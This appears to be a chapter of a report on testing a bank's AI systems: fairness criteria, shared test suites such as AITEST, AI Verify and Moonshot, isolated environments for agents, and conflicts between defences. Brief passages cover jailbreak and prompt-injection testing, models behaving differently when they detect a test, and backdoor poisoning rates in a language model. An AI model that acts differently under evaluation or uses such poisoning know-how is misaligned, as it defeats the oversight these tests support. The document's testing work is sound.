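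Stereotype benchmarks are easy to run and compare, but a good score on one doesn't reliably predict fair behaviour. Kristian Lum and colleagues tested this for gender and occupation in a 2025 paper. They compared three standard measures, based on short answers, with measures of bias in longer, more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, inventing profiles of typical users and preparing English exercises. The two sets of results did not correlate significantly. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the realistic tasks.

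Other research from 2025 is more favourable to association tests. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models trained to avoid expressing prejudice, and found widespread stereotypes when they asked the models to pair words with groups. Their word test helped predict which models would make biased choices, for example about which of two people should get a particular job. But those choices were also short and artificial, so the finding doesn't contradict Lum and colleagues on realistic tasks.

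Even a decision test can be too simple. Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models decide which job applicants to interview. Models that seemed fair with a simple prompt became biased when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A benchmark that tests only for traditional stereotypes could easily miss a bias in that direction. The bias also did not show in the models' written reasoning.

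The bank should therefore use stereotype benchmarks to look for obvious problems and rely on decision tests for its verdict. It could take 1,000 real applications, give each one a man's name and then a woman's, and run both versions through the agent with the full instructions it will have in use. Suppose the agent treats the two versions differently in 40 cases and favours the man in 30 of them. If the agent had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests. The direction matters because a language model's answers can vary between runs, so a few differences in each direction are normal even when the application is unchanged.

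Names can suggest age and social class as well as sex or ethnicity, so the tester should use many different ones. The test should cover more than approvals. An agent might approve both versions but ask one applicant for three extra documents, or give one a vaguer answer about how to appeal.

### Who should choose the criterion

Choosing a fairness criterion means deciding which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Testers have no special authority to decide this. If the deployer decides alone, it can calculate every metric and then choose one its model passes. Regulators are more independent, but one rule for every industry would suit many uses poorly. Equal selection rates may be a sensible goal for advertising a training course but a harmful one for lending, where a loan someone can't repay can ruin them.

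The people affected often know things that others don't. Rejected loan applicants might say that a wrongful refusal made them lose a flat, while people in debt might say that the bank was too willing to lend. They won't all agree, so consulting them can't replace a decision by someone accountable for it.

The regulator, the bank and the tester should divide the work. The regulator should say which groups every lender must compare, which figures it must report and which differences are illegal. Within those limits, the bank should choose its main criterion and pass mark after consulting applicants from the groups concerned, and write down its reasons before it sees any results. The tester should also report results on the other criteria, so that readers can see who is worse off under the bank's choice, and in what way.

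For the lending model, a reasonable choice would be to require good calibration in each group and equal rejection rates, within a stated tolerance, among people who would repay. The bank doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so to measure those rates it would have to approve a small random sample of the people it normally rejects, with loans small enough that a default would do little harm. Without that sample, it can measure selection rates and run swap tests, but it has to estimate how often it rejects people who would have repaid, which is the error rate that matters most to rejected applicants.

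## One suite for many kinds of model

The bank has five types of model and six properties to test, which makes 30 combinations. If each combination needed separate software, a single suite would be little more than a collection of 30 tools. The case for a single suite is stronger if much of each test can be reused across types of model.

### What the model types can share

Connecting to the model is the easiest part to share. Whether a model reads loan applications or photographed payslips, the suite sends a request to an address, supplies a password and picks the answer out of the reply. The bank can write a short template for each model, so the rest of the suite doesn't have to handle the differences.

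For every run, the suite can also record the model version, the exact inputs and outputs, the settings, and who or what graded the answers. Reports can have a common layout, with a verdict of pass, fail, inconclusive or not tested.

Sharing the statistics prevents mistakes that even specialists make. A tester needs about 92,000 random prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the co-founder of a testing company puts the number at about 10,000, which would produce at least one such failure only 63% of the time.

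Different types of model can share only part of the process of generating test cases. One program can store the original cases, apply a change, keep each original with its altered copy, and pick out a sample for a person to check. Somebody still has to choose the changes for each type of model.

The suite also needs a definition of a test case that fits every test. In ordinary software, a case is usually one input and its right output. Aggarwal and colleagues found this too narrow when they built AITEST at IBM. Checking accuracy takes one input, a swap test takes a pair, and comparing approval rates takes a whole group of applicants. They therefore define a test case as a set of inputs, with whatever reference values the tester needs to judge the outputs. For an agent, the case also has to include the starting state of the records and tools that the agent will use. With that addition, very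 different tests fit the same form:

| | Payslip reader | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A photograph and a blurred copy | A customer's request to change her address, and a copy of the bank's records |
| Required result | The same figures from both | The new address in her file, and no other change |
| What the suite records | Both sets of figures | Every tool call, and the records afterwards |
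| Metric | Share of pairs with matching figures | Share of runs that leave the records correct |
| Possible threshold | At least 95% | At least 99% |

### What has to differ

The right response to a change depends on the model. AITEST brightens photographs and passes a model if its labels stay the same. For models that forecast a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, it adds a huge constant to every figure and fails a model if its forecasting error stays small. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is wrongly rescaling the test data. That rule is debatable, since a model might be designed to cope with such shifts. A general-purpose suite can't determine whether a small error is a fault without information about the model's purpose.

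Metrics need the same care, because two with the same name can measure different things. Several tools score the "faithfulness" of a chatbot's answer to the documents it has retrieved. AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the documents support the answer or only that they don't contradict it. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that early repayment is free, and the retrieved documents don't mention fees. The answer is faithful only in the second sense.

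Thresholds differ most of all. The bank might accept a speech model that gets 5% of words wrong, but not an agent that attackers can hijack 5% of the time. Even for a single type of system, applications built on large language models (LLMs), the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets no universal pass mark. It gives the example of a medical diagnosis application, which needs a different level of accuracy from one that answers general customer enquiries.

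### A test for every combination

This table gives one test for each combination of property and model type in the bank's system. A real suite would need several tests for most combinations.

| | Tabular | Image | Speech | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Precision and recall on past loans | Share of payslip figures read correctly | Word error rate | Share of customers' questions answered correctly | Share of tasks that leave the records correct |
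| Robustness | Leave boxes empty | Blur the photograph | Add traffic noise | Reword the question | Make a tool time out |
| Security | Find the smallest believable lie that wins approval | Search for tampering that changes the figures | Alter a recording to produce the attacker's words | Run adaptive jailbreaks | Run adaptive prompt injections |
| Explainability | Make the change a rejection letter suggests, and rerun | Hide the area the explanation highlights | **Empty** | Add an irrelevant hint and see whether the reasoning admits using it | Remove a step of reasoning and see whether the action changes |
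| Privacy | Membership inference | Membership inference | Membership inference | Ask for account numbers planted in the training data | Search every tool call for other customers' codes |
| Fairness | Error rates by group | Error rates by group | Word error rate by accent | Swap names and compare answers | Swap names and compare decisions |

The empty cell is for explaining a speech model's transcript. Feature attribution would typically have to score 8,000 numbers for each second of telephone sound, and no single number is meaningful by itself. Researchers have tried scoring longer stretches of sound, but no test of those explanations has become routine. This gap matters less because staff can check a transcript by listening to the recording.

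The other 29 tests aren't equally good. Word error rate is a long-established measure, whereas removing a step of an agent's written reasoning gives no information about reasoning the model never wrote down. The bank couldn't run membership inference on a rented model. A suite should print the whole table in every report, with a verdict in each cell, so readers can see which tests are missing.

Even a full table would leave the connections between models untested. When a customer phones to change a payment, the speech model transcribes the call, the chatbot works out the request and the agent makes the change. If each stage is right 95% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The suite should therefore run some cases through the whole chain and save each stage's output so that a tester can find where a failure began.

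### IBM's AITEST

AITEST was an early attempt at a suite of this kind. Its first version, from early 2021, tested tabular models, text classifiers, forecasting models and the chatbots of the time. Later that year, Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2021), in *Automated Testing of AI Models*, described new tests for images, speech and explainability. The procedure is the same for every type of model:

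1. The tester registers the model by entering its address, the format of its inputs and outputs, and a password, and uploads some training or test data.
2. The tester chooses from the properties that AITEST offers for that type of model and sets the thresholds. When comparing two groups' approval rates, for example, the default is to pass any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25.
3. A separate program for each property generates the test cases. For a tabular model, AITEST first builds a decision tree that imitates the model, then invents realistic applications for every path through the tree.
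4. The central framework sends the cases to the model and passes back the answers. The test programs never see the password, so the bank could use programs from other companies without giving it to them.
5. AITEST displays the metrics and the failed cases, with a short explanation, and the tester can compare them with earlier runs.

This design puts the shared work in the framework and everything specific in the test programs. Aggarwal and colleagues say that a developer can add a new property without changing the framework's code. Later work by Haldar and colleagues supports this, since they added images and speech without much change to the framework.

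The invented applications covered 50% more of the tree's paths than random data did. Compared with data that the developers had set aside for testing, they exposed discrimination between matched individuals on about 16% more paths and robustness failures on about 45% more. The text tests also found problems in all six clients' models that IBM tried, but Aggarwal and colleagues could not describe them because of client confidentiality.

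For images, Haldar and colleagues tested one model that recognises handwritten digits and another that sorts small photographs into ten categories. These are some of the results:

| Change to the image | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 90.3% |
| Rotation | 93.7% | 91.0% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| Zoom and blur | 91.0% | 82.1% |
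| Search for the most damaging noise | 10% | 9% |

Accuracy averaged about 95% on digits and 88% on photographs across all 11 ordinary changes. The search, which uses the model's answers to choose what noise to try next, reduced both models' accuracy to roughly that of random guessing. The models were therefore fairly robust to ordinary changes but completely insecure against this attack. These figures are hard to compare with another model's because Haldar and colleagues don't report how strong each change was. The strength also affects whether a change is fair, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

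For speech, AITEST adds background noise or re-creates the sentence in a synthetic voice with a different accent. Dripping water turned "keep holding" into "keep clothing", and wind turned "I need a minute" into "I need a man". A French accent turned "repeat please" into "he Peter please". These are selected failures with no overall error rate, so they show that the test can find mistakes but not how often the speech model makes them. The synthetic voice may also be at fault, so testers should check that people can understand it.

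For explainability, AITEST measures how well a decision tree can imitate a tabular model. On Adult Income, a public dataset of American census records, fidelity was 91.12%, meaning the tree disagreed with the model about roughly one person in 11. The longest path through the tree had 18 questions. Haldar and colleagues also report an average path of 11.4 questions, but they count every path equally, whether it applies to three people or 3,000, so a typical person might face many more questions or many fewer. AITEST leaves the pass mark to the user.

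AITEST is less comprehensive than Haldar and colleagues claim. It had no privacy tests. It also had only black-box access, so it couldn't inspect a model's weights for a backdoor or prove that small changes to an input would never alter the output. The team planned to add white-box tests later. The suite also predates today's chatbots and agents, so the bank could use it on the lending model, the payslip reader and the telephone line but not on the rest of its system.

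### Singapore's two toolkits

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, maintains the AI Verify Toolkit for what it calls traditional AI and a separate tool, Moonshot, for applications built on language models.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* describes an early version of AI Verify, which could test only supervised models (those that learn from labelled examples) and set no pass mark. According to the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the newer version tests the fairness, explainability and robustness of tabular models, and the robustness of image models to changes such as blur. The foundation's current product page, *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, still lists technical tests only for traditional models.

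The bank should check what each test measures rather than rely on its name. The robustness test for tabular models uses an attack algorithm, so it measures security rather than how the model copes with ordinary errors such as blank fields. The eight fairness metrics in the main list all depend on recorded outcomes, which may be biased, and none compares approval rates between groups. The bank should also run Veritas, the toolkit's separate assessment for financial companies.

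AI Verify's tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, but running them may require more access. AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* explains that a tester can query a tabular model wherever it is running, but has to upload an image model together with the code that prepares its inputs. An outside auditor who could only query the payslip reader therefore couldn't use the toolkit on it.

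AI Verify also has process checks for whether an organisation has done certain work and kept evidence of it. Among other outcomes, they cover regular testing for safety and possible harms. The toolkit's documentation mentions 85 criteria under 11 principles, while AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, including 17 on safety and one on explainability. The longer list is probably newer, because the foundation extended the framework to generative AI in 2025. These checks can show that the bank tests its chatbot regularly, but not that the chatbot's answers are right.

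Other organisations can reuse the technical tests. A design note from MinBZK, the Dutch interior ministry, describes packaging them so that the ministry's own software could start a test, follow its progress and process the results. The note lists as a drawback that the ministry would depend on the models and data formats AI Verify supports, and anyone else who builds on a shared suite takes on the same risk.

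The Starter Kit provides guidance for testing applications built on language models, and Moonshot provides the software. The first full version of the Starter Kit, from January 2026, covers five risks: wrong answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. This list includes safety, in the form of undesirable content, but leaves out explainability. Testers begin with the outputs of the whole application, then test parts such as the document search and the filters, especially when the outputs are disappointing.

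IMDA recommends ready-made benchmarks for only three of the five risks. It leaves out biased decisions and data leaks because tests for those risks depend too much on what the application decides and which files it can open. Most of the recommended benchmarks on Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development when the guide came out.

Moonshot comes in two editions. AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* describes version 0.7.6, from early 2026, as a beta. IMDA also offers a "general availability" edition, which can test an application automatically whenever developers update it. Its first tests are for applications that answer questions. The documentation for both editions follows an earlier draft of the Starter Kit, which covered four risks, and includes no Starter Kit test for biased decisions. IMDA notes that AI Verify's bias tests also work on language-model applications, so the bank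 would need both Moonshot and AI Verify to test its chatbot.

The tests listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* range in size from 25 prompts to 198,884. The test of financial advice, probably the most relevant to a bank, has 25. If the chatbot passed all of them, the bank could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 11% of such prompts. The test also counts advice as acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, so a chatbot might pass by attaching one to bad advice. The accuracy tests are larger but less relevant to the bank. One has 17,487 questions on subjects from mathematics to American history, but it can't show whether the chatbot knows the bank's own repayment terms.

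Together, AITEST and the two Singapore toolkits have documented tests for these properties:

| Suite | Tabular | Image | Speech | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEST (2021) | Accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness | Accuracy, robustness, security | Accuracy, robustness, fairness | Text classifiers and older chatbots only | None |
| AI Verify Toolkit 2.0 | Accuracy, security, explainability, fairness | Accuracy, robustness | None | Fairness | None |
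| Moonshot's Starter Kit tests | None | None | None | Accuracy, security, privacy | None |

### What happened when companies tested real applications

Between March and May 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used language-model applications with 16 testing companies. The pilot is good evidence about how people test, but because IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the results, it can't show whether the applications were safe or whether the tests found their faults.

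The organisations wanted different things tested. Fifteen of the 17 tested for inaccuracy, five for unfair bias, only three for security and only three for data disclosure. A Malaysian customer-service chatbot had to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities, while a hospital worried about wrong facts in summaries of patients' reports. Changi Airport also measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

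Ready-made benchmarks were of limited use for this. Testers used them for five applications, simulated scenarios for ten, and application-specific data for nine. (The summary of the pilot's report ranks application-specific data first, but the report's chart ranks simulation first.) Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most ended up with a few hundred test cases, and many spent 50 to 100 hours on the whole exercise. Preparing the cases was much of the work, and a general suite can't supply most of them.

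Automation can help people write tests. For a road-safety chatbot, testers had a language model generate questions from the document the chatbot relied on. At Changi Airport, testers invented types of user with the airport's help, then generated large numbers of prompts automatically. Somebody who knows the subject still has to check the results. For example, a general quality score for a summary of a colonoscopy report might give every fact equal weight, when a wrong number of polyps should fail the whole summary.

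Even the connection, in theory the easiest part to share, caused trouble. Most testers had their own testing platforms but found it hard to install them inside the other company's network in the time available. Five pairs had problems with access to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality or security, and four with seeing what happened between the input and the final answer. The bank could avoid much of this by building a connection for testers and a log of each stage into its system from the start.

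Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends how often to check on a patient, shows why the log matters. The original test compared the finished text with an expert's answer. The testers then also checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether its recommendation followed from those facts under the standard medical guideline. If the recommendation is wrong, the hospital can now tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both extra checks used ordinary program code, so they didn't depend on another language model's judgement.

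The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total probably includes the original 17, since the latest group had 13. Despite its name, the sandbox offers neither a testing environment nor regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

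### Claimed and documented coverage

Several other suites sound broader than they are. Zhu and colleagues call AI-Compass comprehensive, but they validated it on six models and three datasets, covering image classification, object detection and text classification. It tests resistance to attack and the quality of explanations, and examines individual neurons. It usefully scores explanations with both a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked inputs, and the reverse, which adds them. Its main modules do not include fairness or privacy, and the experiments include no tabular or speech models.

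An older release of Giskard, an open-source tool, is titled *The testing framework dedicated to ML models, from tabular to LLMs*. The range in that title doesn't explicitly include images or speech. Holistic AI's open-source library is meant to cover accuracy, bias, robustness, privacy and explainability. Its best-developed part measures and reduces bias in models that work mainly on tables of data, so the bank might use it for the lending model but would still need other tools for the chatbot.

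In 2024, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which translates the EU's AI Act into benchmarks for language models. Tests of 12 models revealed weaknesses in both the models and the benchmarks, especially for robustness, safety and fairness. COMPL-AI covers many properties but only one type of model, and a good score doesn't establish that a whole system complies with the law.

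Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for evaluating language models and agents. The tester supplies the cases, the procedure for producing answers and the scoring method. Inspect can run an agent's tools in a closed-off environment and record each step. Many ready-made tests are available for it, but the tester still has to choose the relevant ones and set the thresholds. For the bank's chatbot and agent, it would be a better starting point than a suite advertised as testing everything.

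A buyer can check any such claim by asking the supplier to fill in the 30-cell table with the name of a test and one published result for each cell. A cell with a test name but no result is still only a claim, so the buyer should treat it as empty until somebody has run the test.

### Why agents need a test environment

Agents are the hardest systems to cover with a single suite. Only three of the 17 applications in the pilot used a language model to direct an agent's work, and IMDA leaves agents to future versions of the Starter Kit. Singapore has a separate framework for agents, updated in May 2026, but AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes it as guidance on using them responsibly, not a set of tests. Governments are still working out how to test agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a four-month trial with Google of agents that operate a computer.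 Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* covers a joint exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested agents for information leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

The main difficulty is that an agent's score depends on its tools as well as its model. Suppose the bank's agent contacts the credit bureau four times for each application. In the test, the bureau always replies, but in real use one request in 20 fails. About 19% of real applications will then involve at least one failure, while the test will include none. The bank could improve the score by switching to a more reliable bureau, without changing the model. Each result should therefore list the tools, their versions, the agent's permissions and its instructions, and the bank should repeat the test when any of them changes.

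The suite also has to restore the environment after every run. If the agent changes Anna's address in one run and the change is still there in the next, the second run is a different test. The simplest solution is to give each run a fresh copy of the records and delete it afterwards.

Testing each agent separately isn't enough if the bank uses several together. An agent might check less carefully in a team than alone if it treats checking as another agent's job.

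Suppose one agent working alone notices a false payslip 80% of the time. Three agents that each checked as carefully, and made unrelated mistakes, would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each relied on the others and noticed only 30% of false payslips, the team would miss 34% even if their mistakes were still unrelated, which is worse than the single agent's 20%. Testing the agents separately would lead the bank to expect the first result even if the second were true. The bank should plant false payslips in the work of the whole team, with the same roles and instructions as in real use, and count how many the team misses.

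The environment must also be isolated, because an agent with live internet access could send an invented application to the real credit bureau or email a real customer. Telling the agent to stay within the test isn't enough, since it might misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. The bank should block every outside connection by default and give the agent imitation versions of the services it needs, with invented customers and passwords that don't work anywhere else.

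Before any agent runs in the test environment, the tester should run an ordinary program in its place that tries to reach the internet, the bank's real records and the test's own answer key. If any attempt succeeds, the environment isn't ready.

Isolation makes the test less realistic because imitation services are usually tidier than real ones. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The bank can make the imitation more realistic by recording real replies from the credit bureau, including errors and delays, removing customers' details and playing the replies back to the agent. Detection is harder to prevent. A closer copy of the real system gives the model fewer clues, but the tester can't be sure that none remain.

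## Combining results that conflict

When a test reveals a weakness, the bank will usually retrain the model or add a defence, which can damage a property that has already passed its test. After the last repair, someone still has to turn dozens of results into one decision. Averaging them is the obvious method, but it can hide a serious failure.

### Repairs with side effects

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2023 survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, collects research on how a defence against one risk changes other risks. They suggest that these side effects come from overfitting (doing better on training data than on new data) and memorisation (relying on individual training records). For example, training a model to resist attacks tends to make it respond more distinctively to its training records, which makes it easier to work out whether a particular record was used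 in training (membership inference).

They also ran experiments on American census records. In one, they trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained another to treat groups equally:

| | Ordinary model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Ratio of selection rates, by race | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Ratio of selection rates, by sex | 0.30 | 0.91 |
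| Attacker's error when reconstructing a person's data | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The fairer model passes the four-fifths rule, which the ordinary one fails badly. The fairer model is 6.4 points less accurate, but people's data is slightly harder to reconstruct from its outputs. That privacy benefit disappears when the models use 20 or 30 inputs instead of ten.

### Robustness against accuracy

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, present a software library for measuring the side effects of this and other defences. None of the 11 earlier libraries they examined covered security, privacy and fairness together. These are some of their results for adversarial training, all at the same nominal attack strength:

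| Data | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 82.0%, 82.9% | 42.4%, 80.3% |
| Pictures of clothes | 85.7%, 84.9% | 42.5%, 74.6% |
| Faces | 82.9%, 77.8% | 18.0%, 55.1% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 83.3%, 70.7% | 9.1%, 38.9% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on census records, but it reduced accuracy by nearly 13 points on photographs, where the model was still wrong most of the time under attack. A bank that had seen only the photograph results might decide not to protect its lending model, even though the defence could have almost no effect on that model's accuracy.

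Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is unavoidable in one simple, artificial setting. In that setting, one input matches the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many other inputs each give a weak hint. Together the hints are almost always right, but the attacker can shift each one slightly so that together they point to the wrong answer. A model that uses only the first input is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A model that is 99% accurate has to rely on the hints when they contradict the first input, and the theorem shows that its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

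*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies that a model that is both accurate and robust exists if examples of different classes are always far enough apart. It found such gaps in several image datasets, so the losses on photographs probably reflect the limits of current training methods. The theorem doesn't apply to lending, because two applicants can fill in identical forms and only one of them may default, which leaves no gap between the classes.

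*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites studies that found a trade-off for ordinary changes, such as noise, similar to the one for attacks. It also cites training methods that reduce it.

A suite can show the trade-off by reporting two kinds of error separately. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into the errors it makes anyway and the extra errors an attacker can cause. If the payslip reader misreads 5% of ordinary payslips, and an attacker can make it misread another 30%, its error under attack is 35%. A repair that changes these figures to 12% and 10% reduces the total to 22% but more than doubles the errors for honest customers.

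### Privacy against accuracy for small groups

A model trained with differential privacy will usually learn a pattern that appears in 5,000 records, but it may miss one that appears in 50. Suppose 300 of the bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a small group, and the lending model is wrong for 7% of all applicants before private training. After private training, it is wrong for 7.2% of the large group and 25% of the small one. The overall error rate is 7.7%, so the model still passes a test that allows 8%.

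*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites experiments in which private training widened the accuracy gap between large and small groups in tweets and in photographs of faces and wildlife. But the paper's own private classifiers for medical images, which started from pretrained models, had no larger gaps than non-private ones.

The paper also cites a proof that no useful classifier can combine exact differential privacy with exact equal opportunity, which here would mean approving the same share of good payers in each group. When δ is 0, any model that the training program could produce from one dataset could also come from a dataset that differs by one record. Changing one record at a time can turn the first dataset into any other, so the same model could come from any dataset. A program that always produced exactly fair models could therefore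 produce only models that are fair on every possible dataset, such as one that approves everybody. The proof rules out a guarantee of exact equality, but the bank could accept a gap of half a percentage point.

*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, for some data with many tiny groups and under some extra assumptions, any private method that is accurate overall must be less accurate for those groups.

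Private training can also improve security. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters by altering some of its 67,349 training records:

| Altered records | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, private training (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Private training limits the influence of any one record, but not the combined influence of thousands of records that teach the same thing. Testers would have concluded that it stops backdoors if they had tried only 67 altered records, or that it does nothing if they had tried only 3,367. They therefore need to test for side effects at several attack strengths.

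### Explanations against privacy

Every explanation gives an attacker extra information. Some methods explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, which *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a direct breach of privacy. For example, a bank using such a method would show a rejected applicant other customers' files.

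Other explanation methods leak private information less directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes how attribution scores can have different statistics for training records and new ones. It also cites research in which a surrogate was more vulnerable to membership inference than the model it imitated. A bank that publishes a decision tree as a surrogate to explain its lending model should therefore run its privacy tests on the tree too.

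*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) attacked 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier research had reported. It then reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95% by adding noise to the explanations, capping extreme scores or hiding some of them. On average, the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness. If that holds for lending, the conflict is real but can be reduced with little loss of usefulness. However, the paper measured usefulness with a computed score, so the bank would still need to check that people can use the altered explanations.

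Explanations can also reveal facts about the training data as a whole. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tried to tell from explanations alone whether women made up 50% or 10% of a model's training data. With 15 inputs, the best attack was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 inputs, the same attack did no better than guessing, which they take as evidence that more inputs reduce the leak. But in another of their tests, attack accuracy was 70% on the same network with all 42 inputs, so the number of inputs can't fully account for the difference.

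### What is proved and what is only observed

| Conflict | Proved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | Unavoidable for some artificial data, avoidable in principle where classes are well separated | Large losses on photographs, none on census records |
| Differential privacy and equal accuracy | Exact versions of privacy and equal opportunity can't coexist in a useful classifier | Wider gaps in several experiments, but not in all |
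| Explanations and privacy | Displaying training records reveals them by definition | Attribution scores leak membership, by amounts that depend on the method |

The conflict among fairness criteria is also proved, by simple arithmetic. Most other side effects are only observed, and often on small models.

The widest evidence for language models comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which examined 32 models modified to reduce harmful output, bias or privacy leaks. In 128 of 166 comparisons with the unmodified models (77.1%), there was a statistically significant change in a risk that the defence wasn't meant to affect. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight such results. Most of the changes were for the worse, and some more than doubled the other risk. Defences against bias mostly increased privacy risks. Direct questions sometimes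 missed damage that data-extraction attacks revealed, so a simple recheck after a repair may be falsely reassuring.

Defences can also undo each other. For example, a developer may plant a backdoor in a model as a watermark, so that they can prove ownership of a stolen copy, but private training can erase it. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) found no settings that kept both working well, although another approach avoided the conflict. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) predict a conflict if the second defence overwrites the first one's changes or removes a weakness that the first relies on. In tests on 30 new combinations, this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on conflicting and compatible combinations) of 86%.

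That is good enough to help the bank choose which defences to try, but not to replace testing, particularly since the rule ignores the effect on the model's accuracy. After any repair, the bank should rerun the whole suite on the repaired version and compare every result with the previous one.

### An average, a minimum or a profile

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models, and the suite gives each a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy, robustness and security.

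| Method | Model A: 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | Model B: 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Minimum of 0.70 on each property | Fail | Pass |
| Profile with no total | Excellent accuracy and robustness, very poor security | Moderate on all three |

A **weighted average** multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. If the weights are equal, model A wins because its high scores elsewhere make up for its poor security, even though high accuracy doesn't protect a model from attack. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Raising security's weight from 33% to 36%, with the rest split equally, is enough to make model B win.

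The choice of scale can matter even more than the weights. Suppose a model approves 10% of one group and 3% of another. Scoring fairness as the ratio of the two rates gives 0.30, while scoring it as 1 minus the difference gives 0.93. Both calculations are correct, but the first could sharply lower the model's average score and the second would barely affect it.

More elaborate formulas don't remove these choices. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* tries to make scoring less subjective with TrustRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. A person draws a network of the system's parts and requirements and declares some of them trusted, and the algorithm spreads trust along the links. In the paper's hypothetical example, the same untested system scores 0.18 for accuracy when the trusted set is accuracy and reliability, and zero when the set is reliability and the fallback plan.

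Setting a **minimum for each property** prevents a strength in one from hiding a weakness in another. Choosing the minimums still requires judgement, but people can debate each one separately. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and found inconsistent criteria even among similar methods in similar industries, so the bank can't simply look up its thresholds. Small differences can also decide the result. If every minimum were 0.70, a model scoring 0.99, 0.99 and 0.69 would fail, while one scoring 0.70 on everything would pass. Because the properties conflict, there may be no available model that meets every minimum. The bank would then have to lower a threshold openly, restrict what the model does, or not use it.

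A **profile** lists the results side by side, with their intervals and no total. This keeps the most information, but it settles a comparison between two models only when one is at least as good as the other on every result. Otherwise readers have to weigh the results themselves, and a busy reader may look only at accuracy.

The bank would do best to set minimums first, then use profiles to choose among the models that meet them. If it also wants an average, it should calculate one only for those models, publish the weights before testing, and report whether a small change in the weights would alter the ranking.

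### Sixty tests and a false alarm

The more minimums a system has to meet, the more likely it is to miss one by chance. Two tests for each of the 30 combinations of property and model type make 60 tests. Suppose every part of the system is good enough, but each test has a 5% chance of failing it through bad luck. If the tests are independent, the system has only a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 60, and it will fail three tests on average. Real tests often overlap, which usually makes the system more likely to pass every test but leaves the average number of failures at three.

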